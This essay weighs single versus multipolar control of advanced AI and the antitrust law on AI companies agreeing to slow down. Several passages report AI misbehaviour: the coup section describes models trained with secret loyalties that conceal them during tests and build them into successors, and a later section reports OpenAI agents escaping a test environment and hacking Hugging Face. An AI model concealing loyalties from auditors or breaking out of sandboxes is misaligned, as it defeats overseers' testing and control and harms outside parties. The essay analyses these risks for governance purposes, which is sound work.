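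## Is it safer for one actor or many to control advanced AI?

One way to prevent a war over AI would be a single project, in which one company, state or coalition controls all frontier development. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent actors control advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. A single project would have no rival to fight or race against, but also none to stop it from abusing its power.

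### How rivals restrain one another

AI could strengthen existing dictators and help new ones take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in a democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of a developer could train models with secret loyalties, which the models would hide during tests and build into their successors. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so controlling a small part of an automated army might be enough.

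Rival developers make all of this harder. An auditor needs skills close to the developer's own to find a secret loyalty. If one project were far ahead, no outsider would have those skills, and the project's own AI auditors might share the loyalty. With several similarly capable developers, an army could buy from more than one and use each company's systems to monitor the others'. But if several arms makers built on one developer's model, a plotter would need to corrupt only that model. Competition also pushes developers to sell their best models quickly, which gives the rest of society similar tools.

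Rivals can do this only if they are close behind. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that, once AI takes over AI research, there is a 40 percent chance that better software alone will produce three years of progress at today's pace in the first four months. A four-month lead would then resemble the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They also think the risk of a coup remains serious with several developers, because executives or senior officials could still exploit their positions. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government the best AI systems so they could check one another.

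In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) makes a broader case for spreading power. He co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and wants technologies that protect people even if no one trustworthy is in charge. He imagines a dangerous virus appearing in 2042, when air filters are already common, pocket testers can detect the virus in a breath, and anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine. The outbreak dies out when 60 percent of people follow simple precautions. A central authority might have done worse, since the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

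But Buterin doesn't favour spreading every technology. Where attack is easier than defence, he argues, spreading power brings a constant risk of catastrophe until somebody offers protection and takes permanent control.

Users can also leave a bad provider if they have an alternative. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes making leaving easier by building products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission.

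But the freedom to leave can weaken good oversight as well as bad management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Buterin complained that OpenAI's structure had "centralized power in an undemocratic and unaccountable board" (Fortune, 2023). Yet the board was also supposed to stop OpenAI from doing something dangerous, and it could not keep Altman out, partly because a rival was ready to hire everyone.

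Finally, whoever trains a model decides what it refuses to do and how it discusses politics and religion. A single project would make those decisions for everyone, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

### What a single project offers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton would have no competitors to rush it, so it could spend as long as it liked on safety. It could also stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

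Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If some possible AI systems are black balls, several projects working separately are more likely to build one than a single careful project. A single dominant actor might also emerge without anyone choosing it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if its AI then improved quickly enough.

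Some proposals call for a single national project. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Other proposals call for an international project that would include China.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar weigh merging Western AGI developers into a single project. A merger would end most racing between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could slow that race without a merger. A merger would also remove some useful rivalry, since competitors scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

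The effect of merging developers on the race with China is less clear. Suppose three American developers have 20 units of computing power each and three Chinese developers have 4 each, a ratio of five to one. If only the Americans merge, the ratio rises to 15 to one. If the Chinese developers merge in response, it falls to 60 to 12, which is five to one again. Even a longer lead might not result in more caution, because a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

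A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help in securing them, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it.

Forethought concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Designers could give the project an independent board, limits on lobbying and a duty to let other companies sell its models. But the project would keep these rules only as long as its leaders or the government wanted to, whereas a company with competitors has to satisfy customers to survive.

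People who agree about what merging AI projects would do can still disagree about whether to merge them, because the answer depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts that risk below 10 percent. Suppose a single project would cut it by a third but raise the risk of dictatorship from 2 percent to 8 percent. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 9 percent would expect the project to lower that risk by 3 points and raise the risk of dictatorship by 6, and would reject it. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 60 percent would expect a 20-point reduction for the same 6-point increase, and would accept it.

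### Why a race for dominance might defeat itself

Supporters of a national project usually assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing irrational.

To be decisive, the system would have to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, so the rival might attack the project before it was finished. A racing state could avoid an attack in three ways, none of them promising. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The state might hide the project, but the data centres and power supply would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make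 a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

If the project survived, its own government might lose control of it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up, but a sudden leap would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system could be controlled, the few people controlling it could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as they could a foreign army, and so end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

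Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. The table shows what one state gets in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine, so very little trust is needed. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be above one half, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that even the winner of a race gains little. A government that expected to control its AI and avoid a war would value racing alone at more than 2.

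Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent, or if the dangers of war and dictatorship raised the risk from building it first above 20 percent.

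They think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This seems too optimistic, since American developers are pursuing superintelligence in the same kinds of data centres that serve their customers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither argument counts against a joint project between the rival states.

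### Five actors with a 10 percent risk each

Suppose one actor controls advanced AI and has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure. If five actors control it instead, and each independently has the same chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If any single failure is disastrous, the risk is therefore about four times the risk with one actor. If harm requires all five to fail, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

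Both figures assume that the failures are independent. The table's second column assumes a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes all five actors fail, and each actor's own flaws bring its total risk back up to 10 percent. In the last column, all the risk is shared.

| Failures needed for disaster | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Two | 8.1% | 7.4% | 10% |
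| Three | 0.86% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Shared flaws lower the first figure, because failures that happen together are concentrated in fewer possible outcomes. They raise the last figure 5,000-fold, so five actors offer much less protection than the independent case suggests. Nobody has measured how much risk frontier developers share, but it is probably a lot, because they use similar designs, train on much of the same text, hire from one another and buy chips made in the same factories. If some also train on a rival's answers, as Anthropic alleges, they may copy the rival's flaws.

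The number of failures needed to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. A single model that helped somebody release an engineered virus could be enough for a disaster, while users would be left without an alternative only if every provider became abusive. A coup falls in between, since the plotter must succeed and the others must fail to notice or respond. Buterin's defensive technologies would increase the number of failures needed for some harms. With good air filters everywhere, for example, one virus might no longer be enough to cause a disaster.

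Each actor's 10 percent risk would probably also change with the number of actors. If racing doubled it to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of five actors would fail, assuming independent failures, would be 67 percent. A single project that used its extra time well might reduce its risk to 5 percent. For disasters that need only one failure, this is a strong argument for having fewer actors.

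### When the most optimistic actor decides

Several careful actors can cause a disaster even if everyone means well and nobody has an accident. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N actors who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step's true value is V, but each actor estimates it as V plus a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one actor takes a harmful step is 1 − F(−V)^N.

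Suppose an action's true value, V, is −1, and each actor's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One actor alone will mistakenly judge the action worthwhile 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five. The average judgement is no worse, but the most optimistic actor now decides for the whole group. Similarly, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm.

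One remedy is for each actor to ask what it would mean if everyone else had decided against the step. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four actors should each go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error in estimating it. A majority vote also works well. With five actors and the numbers above, it would approve the harmful step only 3 percent of the time.

The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If a step is worth +1 and any of five actors can block it, the chance that at least one will wrongly do so is 58 percent. Many international projects face this risk because they give every member a veto.

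Bostrom and colleagues also discuss an objection based on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Ellsberg's example is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, but it supports releasing documents more strongly than it supports releasing a technology that nobody can take back.

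Unlike the actors in this model, AI developers profit from going ahead. They are therefore likely to err in the same direction, and a vote among them would correct much less than a vote among actors with independent errors. Adding an outsider with no stake in the product would improve the decision more than adding another developer.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads power further than adding another company does. Users can keep running the model if its maker raises prices, changes the rules or disappears. But publishing is a decision one developer can make for everyone, and nobody can reverse it or monitor every user, so releasing a dangerous model is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

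Davidson and colleagues see a trade-off between coups and proliferation. If only one group has a dangerous capability, it may use it to seize power, but if everyone has it, terrorists do too. They recommend deciding separately for each kind of capability:

- Developers should usually share skill in strategy widely.
- Defenders of critical systems should get hacking skills first, so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them.
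- Employees and auditors should have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody can use it to hide secret loyalties.
- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, with no wide release.

Open weights don't allow such distinctions, because a model that is good at strategy may also be good at hacking.

Open weights may also spread less power than they seem to, because whoever has more chips can run more copies of the same model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as capable as a human expert. Someone with the same weights but only one computer would not be a serious check on that company.

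Open-weight models trail the leaders by 93 days. If a developer automated its research and made three years' worth of progress in four months, that lag would be equivalent to more than two years. Open weights could therefore protect users from an abusive provider today but fail to restrain such a developer.

However, keeping a model's weights secret only delays others from getting the same capabilities. Buterin expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. If he is right, a developer that withholds a dangerous model gives society a few years to strengthen its defences, but this helps only if somebody uses that time to do so.

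### Losing influence without a coup

Even if no single actor seized power, competition among many could gradually take power away from people in general. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and people without wages would have less influence as consumers.

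Competition can lead companies to replace human managers with AI even if none of them wants to. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $97 to make, and replacing human managers with AI saves $5 per unit. Once most companies have done so, competition pushes the price down to $95. A company that keeps its managers still has costs of $97 and loses $2 on every sale. It must either replace them or close, even if its owners and customers would all prefer human managers.

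States face similar pressure, because a government that requires humans to make decisions may fall behind one that lets AI make them. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens than governments funded by taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines as its police and army, could ignore its citizens at even less risk to itself.

People could respond by voting to raise taxes on AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could only shift the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their work. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

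This argument rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, since no economy has yet run mostly without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Progress might well be interrupted, for instance by voters who still have power when the first large job losses arrive. Kulveit and colleagues agree that the outcome isn't inevitable, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

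A single project would remove some of the pressure to hand decisions to AI, because no competitor could undercut it for keeping people in charge. But it would need citizens even less than an oil state does, and citizens could not turn to anyone else. The risk that people gradually lose influence is therefore a better argument for rules that bind all competitors, such as requiring humans to make certain decisions, than for having only one developer.

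### Designs in between

Some proposals keep several companies but put the most dangerous work under common control. They differ in what they leave to competition.

| | Under central or joint control | Left to competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulated developers** | Permission for the largest training runs | Research, training and products |
| **Joint pre-training** | Pre-training and safety tests | Fine-tuning and sales |
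| **International project** | All frontier training | At most, products built on its models |

Forethought suggests that several developers could coexist without racing if a central body had to approve any training run that would produce a significantly more capable model. The decision would then depend on one outside body's judgement instead of the most optimistic developer's, which helps as long as that body is competent and the developers don't capture it.

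Another rule could limit any developer's lead by requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. Effective computation includes gains from better algorithms. If training computation grows about 4.3-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gap takes about 11 months to open. That limit would prevent a permanent lead today, but it would be far too loose if AI research sped up sharply.

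Forethought's second design is a joint project that is allowed only to pre-train models and test their safety. It must then give several private companies access to models close to its best, and those companies compete to adapt and sell them. The project would have no products to earn monopoly profits from, and customers could still change providers. The design's weakness is that developers now make much of their progress after pre-training, so the companies could start a new race at that stage, or the project could demand control of it too.

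On the third design, a shared project, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the advantages and sets out a preferred version. One possible model is Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 under American leadership to run communications satellites. Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss it on Forethought's podcast as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. A similar coalition could give the United States enough influence to persuade it to join, while still giving other members a real say. But if the coalition excluded China, Beijing would see it as much like an American project.

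Buterin proposes joint control over an emergency stop instead of over research. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one unconnected to any military. The bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by withholding their signatures. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army.

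Here any one of the three bodies can veto continuing. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly refusing in a given week, the chance of a needless shutdown within a year would be 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that to about 0.02 percent, but then a body that correctly spotted a danger could not stop the chips on its own.

Governments could more easily reverse a decision to allow several developers than a decision to allow only one. Separate developers can merge later if regulation fails to slow them down. A single project that has pulled far ahead would be much harder to split up, because it would control the technology its opponents would need to challenge it. Unless losing control of advanced AI seems both likely and imminent, this is a good reason to try regulating several developers first.

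## Can AI companies agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

Developers that remain separate can slow down together only if a government makes them or they agree to. Such an agreement may violate competition law, which treats any agreement between rivals to sell less or improve more slowly as suspect. In 2026 the leading American developers said several times that they wanted to slow down together, but they did not publicly agree on a limit.

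### What the companies promised in 2026

By June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of several developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't call for an immediate slowdown or commit themselves or their employers to one. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Mentions of an open letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists are therefore almost certainly about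 this statement, although its signatories are company employees and not all of them are computer scientists.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
- Developers in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
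- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who would also make a common limit more credible because they could check whether each company kept to it. Amodei recognised that talks about such a limit might be illegal and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

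Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. Huamani's account of the replies mentions no speed limit, start date or penalty.

On 29 September, the five leading American developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

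The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the end of the matter, as Basu (2026) interprets it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A developer could comply with all four layers and still double its research on new capabilities. In Gan's model, labs that must spend more on safety but face no speed limit respond by putting more computing power into research.

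Amodei published a second essay in November, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it also delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals.

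| | Who made a commitment | What they committed to | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Proposed for the industry |
| Replies to the essay | Nobody, as far as reported | General support | None |
| White House accord | Six companies | Controls, audits, board oversight and regular meetings | None |
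| Amodei's November essay | Anthropic | First voluntary steps | Proposed as a law |

### Why a slowdown resembles a limit on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

US courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. But some agreements, including price-fixing and limits on output, are usually illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. If three developers agreed to charge at least $30 for a subscription, their plan to spend the extra money on safety would not be a defense. A court would consider the effects on customers and competition if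 the developers instead jointly designed a test for dangerous hacking skills.

Felstead argues that a pause could fall into the *per se* category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The US Justice Department treated slower innovation as a competition problem in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

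A sincere safety pact could look a lot like a cartel from the outside, because developers might profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Each spends heavily on research partly to avoid losing customers to the others. If they all spent less, they could keep roughly the same market shares and save billions of dollars, while customers waited longer for better models. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

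Unlike an ordinary cartel's limits on output, a pact that limited only research could increase the amount of AI on sale today, because developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers. That difference might persuade a court to weigh the pact's effects instead of condemning it outright, but no court has decided such a case about AI.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument could fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges cannot accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward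 AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

The design of a pause also affects the legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until somebody finds a way to make them safe. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but high if they sign a contract to pause together. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

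Precise terms, notification, inspections and penalties would give each developer confidence that the others would stop, but they would also be the best evidence that the companies had made an agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says they accuse the companies of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together.

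The subscribers' theory of harm is that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. To use invented numbers, suppose an improvement is worth $5 a month to each subscriber and a pact delays it by three months. Each subscriber loses $15, so 20 million subscribers lose $300 million, which a court would triple to $900 million. Even a short delay could therefore be expensive for the companies.

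The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to the companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They oppose private agreements between the companies, which they say replace each company's own responsibility with "collective restraint".

The weakest part of their case is the evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. These plaintiffs can cite Amodei's proposal and three favourable replies, but people can support a proposal without agreeing to do anything. Altman even suggested in his reply that OpenAI could start without a joint arrangement.

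The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. This argument seems even weaker, because the statement is a request to the government, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

Proving harm would also be difficult. The plaintiffs would have to show that better models would have arrived sooner without the alleged pact, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved otherwise. Basu reports that OpenAI announced a wide range of new products on 29 September, so the supposed slowdown was not obvious to customers.

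Public statements can still cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, of using an investor call to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. The FTC can challenge such an invitation even if nobody accepts it, but private plaintiffs can't sue under the law the FTC used. Anthropic's offer to pause if others do is much less specific than Valassis's, and its stated purpose is safety. An offer with dates and conditions would be riskier.

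The accord could also give future plaintiffs better evidence. If several companies postponed training soon after one of their regular meetings, a court might more easily infer that they had agreed to do so. The president's support would not necessarily protect the companies. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' informal approval did not make a price-fixing scheme legal.

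The companies had not commented when Huamani's report appeared the day after the filing, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### A pact would also have to satisfy Europe

A waiver from the US government would not protect the companies in Europe, where all of them have customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". Britain's Competition Act 1998 uses almost the same words.

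The EU has already punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' joint work on technical standards. By the same reasoning, shared AI safety tests would be much easier to defend than a promise not to build better models.

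Unlike the American *per se* rule, EU law leaves a possible defence open to any agreement. To use it, the companies would have to meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are necessary to achieve it.
- Substantial competition remains.

Avoiding a catastrophe would obviously benefit consumers. The companies would find it harder to argue that an agreement to slow technical progress also promotes that progress, unless safety counts as part of it. They would also need to show that a milder measure, such as better testing, would not be enough.

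British law has a similar defence and also lets a minister exclude agreements from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In 2023 Britain's competition authority published guidance on environmental agreements that lets companies count the climate benefits to all British consumers, not just those who buy the product. The authority could take a similar approach to AI safety agreements, since most of the people they protect would not be customers of the companies involved.

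### Legal ways to slow down

**Acting alone.** A developer that decides on its own to slow down makes no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Fortune reported that it paused training again in late September after another escape. These pauses show that a serious incident can lead a developer to slow down for a while despite competitive pressure. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no company can afford to slow down by itself, and in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would.

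**Guidance from the antitrust agencies.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead's earlier article in Lawfare suggests the agencies could state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help with the joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

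In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. AI developers could follow this precedent to share test results that reveal dangers. Verifying a slowdown would require more sensitive information, such as training schedules, which would be safer to give to an independent evaluator than to competitors.

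Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for safety cooperation but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. But guidance does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it could not have stopped the September lawsuit.

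Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. Unlike agency guidance, an exemption can block private lawsuits. If it covered only discussions of safety, developers could compare evidence and design a common limit, but they would still need permission to adopt it.

Congress has sometimes reduced the antitrust risk of cooperation between competitors without removing it. A 1984 law requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture pay only actual damages instead of triple. A similar law for AI could exclude discussions of prices or customers, require a regulator's approval and expire after a few years. Developers would then face less risk for a real safety agreement but could still lose in court if they used it to divide the market.

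Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, but they also propose a structure for safety talks, so they don't object to all cooperation.

Felstead considers government limits on AI development the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. A law could also bind developers that would never join a voluntary pact. Companies can lawfully lobby for such a law together. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) supports mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and debating whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

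The obstacle to a government limit is political. In September Trump described efforts to restrict AI as part of a "conspiracy". At the end of that month, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. A government could also set a bad limit, because the companies know more than any regulator about their unreleased models. Evaluators embedded in the companies would reduce that disadvantage.

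Of these options, only a law could both bind unwilling developers and largely remove the antitrust problem. Guidance is easier to get and would be enough for shared testing, but companies would be unwise to rely on it for a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

### Would the leaders benefit from safety rules?

Critics suspect that developers want rules because the rules would hurt their smaller competitors more. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it.

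Fixed compliance costs are one way that shared standards could favor established companies. If evaluators, audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $200 million would spend 25 percent. Established companies would also have more influence over the details of the standards, especially if they wrote them at private meetings.

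Amodei replies that the rules should spare companies that are not at the frontier, a point Lawfare says he has made repeatedly. His November proposals also include measures that a company seeking only protection probably wouldn't request. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be allowed to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Trump has argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, which is nearly the opposite of the critics' complaint.

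A rule can be worth having even if it helps incumbents. Drug testing benefits patients, although large pharmaceutical companies can afford it more easily than small ones. A rule should be judged by whether an alternative could achieve the same safety with less harm to competition. For a limit on the speed of AI development, that depends on which activities it restricts.

Suppose the leader scores 100 on a measure of capability and a challenger scores 80. If a rule allows each to gain at most 10 points a year, and the leader gains all 10, the challenger will still be at least 20 points behind after two years, however good its ideas are. If the rule instead stops everyone at 110 until they pass safety tests, a challenger that gains 20 points a year can catch up in 18 months. The second rule controls the most dangerous models without preserving the leader's advantage, so a developer's willingness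 to accept it would be some evidence that it is sincere about safety.

Exempting small companies is also risky. Moonshot is much smaller than Google but not far behind the leaders, and a small developer's model could cause just as much harm as an equally capable model from a large one. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would therefore make more sense than one based on company size. A start-up could then build ordinary products without the extra expense, but would have to meet the same standards as its larger rivals once it reached the frontier.
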